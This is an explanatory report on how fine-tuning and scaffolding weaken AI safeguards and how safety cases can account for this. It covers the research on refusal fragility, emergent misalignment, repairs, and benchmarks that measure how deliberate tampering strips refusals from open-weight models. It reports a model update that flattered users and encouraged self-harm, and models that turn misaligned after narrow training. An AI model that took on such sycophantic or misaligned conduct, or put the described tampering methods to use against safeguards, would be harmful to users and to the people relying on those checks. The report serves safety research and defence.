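# Fine-tuning and scaffolding that weaken AI safeguards, and how safety cases can account for them

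## Models, safeguards, scaffolds and safety cases

AI safeguards are measures that keep an AI model from helping people do serious harm or from doing harm through its own actions. A developer usually tests a model with its safeguards in place before releasing it, but other people can change the model afterwards. They can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, or build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Either change can weaken a safeguard or bring out an ability that the developer's tests missed. This is a problem for safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting, because they describe the system as the developer tested it.

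### How developers train a model

The models in this report are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and together the weights determine what the model produces from a given input. Training sets the weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of chemistry, law and programming but has had little or no training in how to respond to requests. If given a question, it may continue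 with more questions instead of answering.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning), often based on human ratings. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It is a kind of fine-tuning, so anyone who later fine-tunes the model on other examples is changing the same weights by the same methods.

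Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose makers released the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. Pretraining for the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, used about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by 150 billion tokens of more specialised material. Post-training used 45 billion, less than a hundredth of the pretraining figure, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reused most of that post-training recipe, lists about 2.1 million examples in the recipe's supervised stage. Of these, 10,957 came from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not comply. A person with a modest budget could assemble as many examples as CoCoNot supplied, though this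 alone doesn't show that refusals are easy to undo.

### Fine-tuning with a small add-on

Most fine-tuning is unrelated to refusals. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language that has little presence online. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory and storage.

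A layer of a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Low-rank adaptation freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it: $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The layer then computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

The add-on changes nothing at first because $B$ starts at zero. Its two matrices are thin, so they contain far fewer numbers to set than a full update. If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, a full update has about 151 million numbers, while the two matrices with $r = 2$ have about 49,000 in total. Hu and colleagues made a 35-megabyte add-on for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that takes up 350 gigabytes. The user can keep the add-on as a separate, swappable file or add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, after which the changed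 model runs exactly as fast as the original.

In experiments reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, a well-configured add-on matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, despite its small size. It fell behind when the dataset held more than the add-on could store, and some training settings put it at a disadvantage even on small datasets. According to the article, one server can keep many add-ons in memory alongside one copy of the model. A provider can therefore run a different variant for each of many customers, all on top of the one model that its developer tested.

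### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

Refusal training affects the model's weights, as do some other safeguards. A developer can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, or can train a finished model to suppress its knowledge of a hazardous subject ("unlearning"). These methods differ from refusal training in how much dangerous knowledge the model retains. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still contain the knowledge, whereas a model that was never trained on the material has less for anyone to recover.

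Other safeguards run outside the model. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Account checks establish who a customer is. Providers also monitor usage across many exchanges for signs of misuse, including patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. If they find misuse, they can close the account.

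Developers combine the two kinds of safeguard because each has known weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends this layering, which it calls "defence-in-depth", but notes that attackers still get through at a high rate. Layering helps only while all the layers are running, and who controls them depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it through a service that the provider controls. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish filters with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these as trivial for a user to disable.

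### Scaffolds

A language model takes in text and returns text. Other software does everything else in an AI product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content checks. A scaffold is the part of the surrounding software that lets a model work on a task, using tools, stored memory, standing instructions, repeated attempts and sometimes other models.

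Suppose an online shop's website shows every delivery date one day late, and the owner uses a chatbot to fix it. The owner pastes the faulty code into a window, and the model returns a corrected version but does nothing else. The owner has to copy the code back into the website, and may then discover that it fails for orders placed on 31 December.

A coding agent can use the same model. Its scaffold sends the model the complaint and a list of permitted commands, such as opening a file, editing it and running the shop's tests. The model still outputs text, such as a line naming a file to open. The scaffold reads that line, opens the file and puts its contents into the model's next input. The model then produces an edit, and the scaffold applies it, runs the tests and feeds back the error about 31 December. The loop continues until the tests pass or a limit stops it. The chatbot and the agent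 have the same weights, but the agent acts on real files and receives the resulting errors as new input, and the owner may look only at the end result.

A scaffold can also include safeguards. It can require a person's approval before certain steps, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect anything else. Whoever writes the scaffold decides whether to include these safeguards.

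A post-training enhancement is any improvement to a trained model short of retraining it from scratch, such as better prompts, task-specific fine-tuning or scaffolds. Elicitation tries to bring out the most a model can do with these enhancements, usually to learn how dangerous others could make it.

### Who can change what

Four groups of people can alter a model or its surroundings, with very different reach.

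| Who | What they can change | Safeguards in the weights | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer of a hosted model | Everything: training data, weights, filters, scaffold, terms of access | Survive, and the developer can repair them | Survive, and the developer can tighten them or withdraw the model |
| A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service | The weights or an add-on, by supplying training data; also prompts and scaffold | May weaken | Survive: the provider still runs its filters, account checks and monitoring, and can screen the training data |
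| A builder of agents on a hosted model | Instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts, but not the weights | Survive unchanged, though perhaps untested in this use | Survive for whatever passes through the provider's service; the builder must supply any limits on the tools |
| Anyone holding open weights | Weights, filters and scaffold | Survive until someone trains or edits them away | Survive only if the holder chooses to run them; the developer has no account checks, central monitoring or recall |

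Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards, whether or not anyone intended it. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard. A model's safety gap is how much more usable dangerous capability it has without its safeguards than with them. The wider the gap, the more depends on the safeguards staying in place.

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new training after 6 January 2027, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is retiring. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. The group of customers who can fine-tune hosted models may therefore be shrinking, but businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud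 services in 2026, according to Tessl, a software company.

Open weights differ most sharply from the other arrangements in that a developer can't recall them when something goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights would have the same freedom as someone who downloaded open ones, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

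Open release also has benefits. Researchers can examine a model closely, and people who could never afford to train one can adapt it to their needs. Some analysts therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. A weakness of this standard is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Safety cases

Safety cases come from industries in which a single failure can kill many people. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, regulators of energy, chemicals and transport had mostly set detailed design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe.

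The best-known of these accidents was the fire that killed 167 people and destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that every operator should submit a safety case "in respect of each of its installations" (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to run an offshore installation in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

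The word "each" meant that even rigs of identical design needed separate safety cases. One manager complained about this in the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). But rigs of the same design can have different crews, wells and weather, and the case has to cover those as well as the structure.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, makes the same restriction in *Safety cases at AISI*. It adopts for AI the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by institute researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, breaks a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

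Suppose that a company offers a model, M, as a study assistant on its own website, with an output filter, F.

- **Claim:** M, used through this website with F running, gives a novice no meaningful help in making a chemical weapon.
- **Argument:** M refuses nearly all such requests. F blocks nearly all the harmful answers that slip past the refusals. The company closes accounts that keep trying before they collect anything useful.
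- **Evidence:** test results for M's refusals, error rates for F, monitoring records, and a report from a red team, a group that the company paid to attack the whole arrangement.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case template for placing evidence beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. Passing a thousand tests supports such a claim only if there is reason to think the tests resemble what attackers will do.

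It is uncertain how well safety cases work, despite their long use. The Health and Safety Executive found evidence of a substantial fall in offshore risk, but it took the figures from a limited number of the companies' own safety cases, and the industry had made other changes since Piper Alpha. Critics have long warned that a safety case can give false assurance. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners consider the method effective. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete and sound safety case for AI models much more capable than today's.

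### When others change the system or the setting

The claim about M covers only M with F, used on the company's website. To illustrate how much depends on the system and the setting, suppose M fails to refuse one in 100 harmful requests and F misses one in 50 harmful answers. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer reaches the user once in 5,000 harmful requests.

Suppose a customer fine-tunes M through the company's service, and the training raises the failure rate of its refusals to one in two. With F still running, a harmful answer gets through once in 100 requests. If the weights are open and somebody runs the altered model without F, half of the requests succeed. A scaffold can make a harmful answer more likely without any change to M or F. One that automatically sends 5,000 versions of a request has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the attempts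 are independent, and it can then pass the answer to tools that the company never tested. In all three cases the company's original test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim.

A safety case can allow for some of this in advance. Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a sample case for an imaginary hosted model. It includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompting, and another for further training with more than a tenth of the computing power used in pretraining. Once anyone exceeds those margins, the developer must prepare a new case. This condition is workable for a hosted model because the provider runs the computers and can see at least part of what customers do with the model. A developer who has released the weights cannot reliably tell whether someone has exceeded the margins, and cannot take the model back if they find out.

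## Why further training weakens refusals, even by accident

In the last example, fine-tuning raised M's refusal failures from one in 100 to one in two, but the customer may have meant no harm. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models refuse fewer harmful requests after training on maths problems, customer messages or general questions and answers. The size of the effect varies widely, and researchers disagree about its cause.

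### What the training objective leaves out

Suppose an accountancy firm fine-tunes M on 5,000 questions from clients, each with a good answer. The training algorithm computes a loss, which is high when M gives the firm's answers a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. None of the 5,000 questions is harmful, so the loss doesn't measure how M responds to harmful ones. If an adjustment happens to weaken M's refusals, the loss doesn't rise as a result, so the algorithm doesn't correct the change. Refusal training penalised such changes, but it stopped when the developer finished the model.

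How much one adjustment affects refusals depends on how the two goals bear on the same weights. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which a loss rises as that weight increases. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of the firm's loss. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of a safety loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to refusing harmful requests. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$, and to a first approximation the safety loss changes by

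$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,(g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}).$$

The dot product measures the overlap between the two gradients by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the products. A step that improves the task also improves refusals if the overlap is positive, but weakens them if it is negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, a step size of 0.01, a task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2). The overlap between the gradients is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −5, so one training step on the task raises the safety loss by about 0.05. A different task, with the gradient (2, 1), has an overlap of 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so to a first approximation, a step on that task doesn't affect refusals.

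Real gradients oppose each other far less than the invented pair above, which has a cosine similarity of −0.71. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for no overlap, to 1 for the same direction. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.02 for fine-tuning data with no harmful examples, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. The negative values are consistent with harmful data weakening refusals, but the near-zero value for harmless data does not explain why such data sometimes weakens them severely.

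### What harmless data does to refusals

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and later work builds on it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat with a single pass through collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, a general-purpose collection, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Refusals were consistently weakest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the original refusal training might have covered some subjects better than others.

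Narrower commercial data can also weaken refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports what happened when open-source chat models were trained on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service's customer support. On average, the models gave strong refusals to 42.6 per cent of unsafe requests before this training and less than 10 per cent afterwards. Strong refusals fell most when the messages still contained customers' personal data.

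Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how repeatable such measurements are in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on Alpaca and on a similar dataset called Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds, which fix arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 150 versions on 440 unsafe requests. Harmful answers rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the exact scores varied. In the most extreme case, the same model after the same amount of training on the same data might answer 73 per cent of the requests or 82 per cent, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also shifted when the researchers tested one unchanged version several times, because a model's answers usually involve some randomness. Anyone who compares two repair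 methods with a single run of each could easily mistake a chance difference for a real improvement.

Many such experiments also stop training at an arbitrary point, whereas a real developer stops when the model does its job well. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tied their fine-tuning to a capability goal in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on tasks with checkable answers, such as school maths and science questions, and tracked accuracy and safety over five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then declined. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start. A 4-billion-weight model that started with poor safety had improved, and only the smallest model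 was less safe on average.

This is much more reassuring than the 2023 results, but it is unclear how far it generalises. Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness rise or stay high as training continued. They used general instructions, which have no natural accuracy target, so the difference may come from the data.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some apparent harm came from the scoring. Models they had trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although they contained no harmful information. It thus scored a loss of capability as a loss of safety. Even on coherent answers, Llama Guard's labels didn't consistently match those of a second judge, which checks only whether a model complied. Compliance is also an imperfect measure of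 harm, since Fraser and colleagues' judge counted one essentially harmless answer as fulfilling a hateful request.

The broadest survey, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal ones and versions that the researchers tuned themselves. The changes in measured safety were large, and the same model frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others. *SafeTune* (2026), which covers 16 combinations of model and subject, similarly reports that the effects depended on both. Training on code, for instance, barely affected refusals in some models but affected them much more in others.

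*SafeGene* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks across its five model families from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent. This average hides most of the variation, so a developer who expected M to follow it could badly underestimate or overestimate the change.

### Why refusals are easy to disturb

Fine-tuning does much less damage when its content resembles what the model already writes. Fraser and colleagues had one of their models write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers instead of the originals. Its harmfulness scores rose only slightly and ended far lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them presumably moves the weights less. This doesn't explain why new but harmless content should move the weights in a direction that weakens refusals, if the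 two gradients barely overlap.

#### Drift over many steps

The formula above covers one training step, but a training run has hundreds or thousands. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, and that the damage rises steeply along them. An ordinary task's gradient starts out almost at right angles to those directions, but it changes as the weights change and can bend the path of training towards them.

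In Springer and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning makes a model drift like a car that sets off parallel to a ditch with its steering wheel slightly turned. At first, the drift grows with the square of the training time, $t^2$. The damage to refusals grows with the square of the drift, and so with $t^4$. If training lasts twice as long, the drift is four times as large and the damage 16 times as large. This would explain why refusals can seem stable and then fail suddenly.

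The proof applies to early training and assumes that the model starts out meeting its safety objective perfectly. It also assumes that the task bends the path towards the sensitive directions, so a developer can't use the proof to find out whether a particular dataset will do this.

#### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a simpler weakness, which is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. On a set of harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then took the base version, which had no refusal training, and started its answers with a short apology and refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. The base model had already learned from pretraining that a text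 that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

Refusal training can succeed by changing little more than the first few words of a response. When Qi and colleagues compared the base and finished models token by token on harmful answers, the predictions differed mainly in the first few tokens. Training examples almost never show an answer that starts harmfully and then stops, so the model is barely trained to stop once it has started. Fine-tuning that changes how answers begin can therefore undo much of the protection. Qi and colleagues showed that keeping the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's during fine-tuning preserved most refusals.

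The shallowness may result from the standard training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

#### A few sensitive features and a fragile route

Refusals may be fragile because they depend on a small part of the network. Springer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights made its safety behaviour collapse, whereas removing similar shares elsewhere did little harm to its general ability. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model's answers respond to small changes to its weights in different directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49 per cent of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with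 27 per cent for science questions. If refusals do depend on so few features, a small change in the wrong place could weaken them.

Guo and colleagues think that a model learns to represent harmful requests internally during pretraining, and that refusal training then connects those representations to a refusal. In their account, later fine-tuning damages the connection near the output but leaves the representations intact.

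Training models on just 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful answers from almost none to as many as 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. The opening words favoured at each layer of a damaged model showed that the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. Transplanting internal activity between the original and the damaged model had the most effect on whether the model refused or complied when it was done at the final layer. A few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals. A fixed refusal-style opening halved harmful answers without any change to the weights, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost the ability to recognise a harmful request.

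The same experiments are evidence against conflicting gradients being the main cause. Guo and colleagues picked some sets of harmless examples whose gradients opposed safety, some whose gradients didn't, and some at random. All three kinds of set did comparable damage.

#### No separate place for safety

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no separate set of directions for safety in the weights of five models with 1 to 7 billion weights. If there were such a set, a developer could block changes in those directions and fine-tune freely in the rest. The researchers compared each model's weights before and after safety training and identified the main directions of change. Updates along these directions had unusually strong effects of every kind, not just on safety. Maths training improved maths more, and harmful training made the model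 more harmful.

They also tested the defence directly by training models on maths problems with some harmful examples mixed in, then deleting the part of the update that lay along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness and maths scores fell together. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and hurt maths less.

#### Where the explanations conflict

Some of these findings fit together. The fragile route may be what the first-words account looks like inside the model, since Guo and colleagues took their measurements at the first word of the answer. Refusals could also depend heavily on a few directions that everything else depends on too, which would be consistent with both the concentration that Guo and colleagues measured and the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found.

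The 3 per cent experiment is harder to reconcile with complete entanglement, because safety collapsed while general ability survived. But Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear directions, and a scattered set of individual weights might not show up as one. The findings conflict more sharply over what a harmful request does inside the model. Guo and colleagues can still detect a refusal signal after fine-tuning, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues find that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping patterns of activity. Both could be right if the signal is small compared with the other activity a prompt produces.

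Springer and colleagues' theory also fits poorly with Guo and colleagues' measurements. According to the theory, refusals lie in directions where even small changes do great damage. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had reduced this sensitivity about a hundredfold through most of the network, and that fine-tuning then raised it elevenfold in the last layer. The reduced sensitivity may still be high enough for the theory to work, but the danger seems both to exist from the start and to grow during fine-tuning.

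The best-supported view is that accidental fine-tuning damage disrupts a model's response to harmful requests more than it erases the model's ability to recognise them. Repairs that take little effort would hardly work otherwise. It is much less clear whether anyone can predict from a dataset how bad the disruption will be.

### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals is dangerous when somebody makes a harmful request, but a model with emergent misalignment can behave badly even when the request is innocent. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly across unrelated subjects. According to Fraser and colleagues, Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and its answers to questions unrelated to code became misaligned too.

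Suppose someone asks for advice about a neighbour's barking dog. A model that has only lost its refusals suggests talking to the neighbour, but would explain how to poison the dog if asked. A model with emergent misalignment might suggest poisoning the dog without being asked.

The two problems also differ in the data that causes them. Harmless examples can weaken refusals, while the experiments that produced emergent misalignment used examples with something wrong in them. An organisation could conceivably supply such data by accident, for instance by training on its own insecure code. A standard refusal test could miss the resulting misalignment because the test consists of harmful requests, and the misalignment appears in answers to ordinary ones.

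In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found the effect in Gemma3-4B, a model that handles both images and text. They trained it on narrow harmful datasets using low-rank adapters, and misalignment increased steadily with the rank of the adapter. At the highest rank they report, the misalignment score was 70.7 on tests with images but 41.2 on text alone, so a text-only check would have missed much of the problem.

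A language model assigned these scores, so they may not be fully reliable. One answer that scored 95 described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture. That looks more like incoherence than malice, and it resembles the scoring problem that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found with single-letter replies. Gulati and Raval then trained the model further on harmless examples, which only partly repaired it. Its answer to the same prompt dropped to 55 but was now judgemental and relied on stereotypes.

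### Repairs open to a well-meaning developer

The accountancy firm can't protect M's refusals by screening the training data alone. Toxicity filters can catch openly harmful examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that they let through the harmless examples that weaken safety. The firm also has to constrain the training, repair the model afterwards or run a separate check alongside it.

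#### Constraints during training

The easiest way to constrain fine-tuning is to mix some refusals into the training data, so that the loss rises if the model stops refusing. Qi and colleagues (2023) did this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1 per cent. Both rates were well above the original model's 5.5 per cent. They thought the gap unsurprising, since the model's developer had used a more elaborate method than training it to imitate sample refusals.

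Qi and colleagues (2024) penalised changes to the first five tokens of an answer much more heavily than changes to later tokens. The method follows from their account of why refusals fail and needs no extra safety data.

The *SafeGrad* method of Yi and colleagues works on the gradients. At each step it compares the task gradient with a safety gradient, which it computes from a small set of trusted safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

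$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

With the invented gradients from earlier, the overlap is −5 and the squared length of the safety gradient is 5. The corrected task gradient is (3, −1) + (−1, 2) = (2, 1), which has no overlap with the safety gradient. The method then adds a step that improves safety. Springer and colleagues object that defences of this kind deal only with the first-order effect and miss the later drift. The objection applies only partly to *SafeGrad*, because it recalculates both gradients at every step. However, Yi and colleagues' main tests used data with harmful examples mixed in, which is where the gradients conflict most, so they are weaker evidence about purely harmless data.

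Training a low-rank add-on instead of all the weights also gives some protection. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the early collapse of refusals, but the benefit shrank as the training data grew.

#### Restoration afterwards

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model, or downloaded somebody else's version, needs a repair that can be applied after fine-tuning. *SafeGene* is a reusable safety add-on for different fine-tuned versions of a model. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and runs a small network beside them, which uses the model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts and substitutes a refusal. A second network generates this small network for each fine-tuned version from a few sample prompts, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one.

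| Repair | Source | Harmful answers, without → with repair | Task score, without → with repair | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the training data | Qi and colleagues (2023) | 31.8% → 19.7% at best | Not reported | GPT-3.5 Turbo, general instructions |
| Limits on changes to opening words | Qi and colleagues (2024) | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries of conversations |
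| Limits on changes to opening words | Qi and colleagues (2024) | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths |
| Removal of conflicting gradients | Yi and colleagues | 49.4% → 4.0% | 94.3 → 93.7 | Gemma-3-4B, sentiment classification with 5–25% harmful examples |
| Reusable safety add-on | *SafeGene* | 39.9% → 28.4% | 90.1 → 90.1 | Five model families, four tasks |
| Side network | Aliev and colleagues | 19–31% → below 1% | Within 1% on average | Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, on tasks held back from the repair's own training |

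The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different models, harmful requests and judges. Comparisons within one study can also be unfair. *SafeTune* warns that some methods start from the original model and others from the damaged one, which can differ by as much as 64.5 percentage points.

Limiting how much fine-tuning can change the opening words of an answer reduces the gains from fine-tuning more on some tasks than on others. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the limit had almost no effect on performance at writing summaries. On maths, it removed about a quarter of the improvement from fine-tuning while preventing a small loss of safety. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the other model in that study, hardly needed the protection, because its rate of harmful answers was still below 3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on three harmless tasks.

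The side network has the best figures in the table, but it adds 3 to 4 per cent to the size of the model, and the system that generates it must first be trained on many fine-tuned versions. It also works as a filter, so it doesn't repair the underlying model. More generally, these repairs help people who want to keep the refusals but do little against someone trying to remove them.

#### Retesting

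Because the effects are hard to predict, both *SafeTune* and Khan and colleagues conclude that developers should test the fine-tuned version itself. The firm should test the exact version of M that its clients will use, since another pass through the data can change the result. To choose between training methods, it needs several seeds for each. It should use more than one automatic judge, and a person should read a sample of the answers to catch gibberish that a judge has marked as dangerous. Tests with harmful requests won't reveal emergent misalignment, so the firm also needs to ask M ordinary questions, including some unrelated to tax.

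This work is manageable for one firm with one model, but it is a much bigger job for everyone who shares modified models online. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models.

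## Deliberate removal of safeguards from open-weight models

The accountancy firm wants to keep M's refusals, but some people fine-tune models to remove them. If the weights are open, the only obstacle is whatever resistance the developer built into the model.

Someone can remove a model's refusals by training it further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, or by editing its weights directly, which needs no training. They can also change the model's internal activity while it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) traces direct editing to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request. This finding fits the evidence that refusals are fragile because they depend on a few sensitive features.

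### What TamperBench tests

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful a determined person could make 21 open-weight models. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, had up to 8 billion weights, and included both base models and finished assistants. Five were versions of one Llama assistant that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two used harmless training data, to imitate an accident, and six used harmful data. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

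The result of fine-tuning depends heavily on settings such as the length of training, so a model can look resistant to tampering just because the tester chose poor settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search that tried 40 combinations of settings for each of nine kinds of tampering, or 360 attempts per model. From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that originally scored 50 per cent had to score at least 45 per cent after tampering.

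The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing. An average of 0.75 could therefore come from a model that answers three-quarters of the requests perfectly and refuses the rest, or from one that answers all of them fairly well. The judge's scores agree closely with those of human raters, but the judge doesn't test whether the instructions work, so it can give a high score to a convincing answer that is wrong.

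### Every model failed

The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The average across malicious types of tampering was almost as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to find the best method. Training based on jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals) did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary training on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82. Disturbing the models' internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on those with 7 or 8 billion weights.

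The highest of 360 scores is bound to be partly due to luck, because results vary so much from run to run. This matters less for a worst-case estimate than for a comparison of repair methods, since an attacker can also try many times and keep the best result.

A high score after tampering also doesn't show how much the tampering changed the model. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, among the highest scores in the study, but it had already scored 0.64 before.

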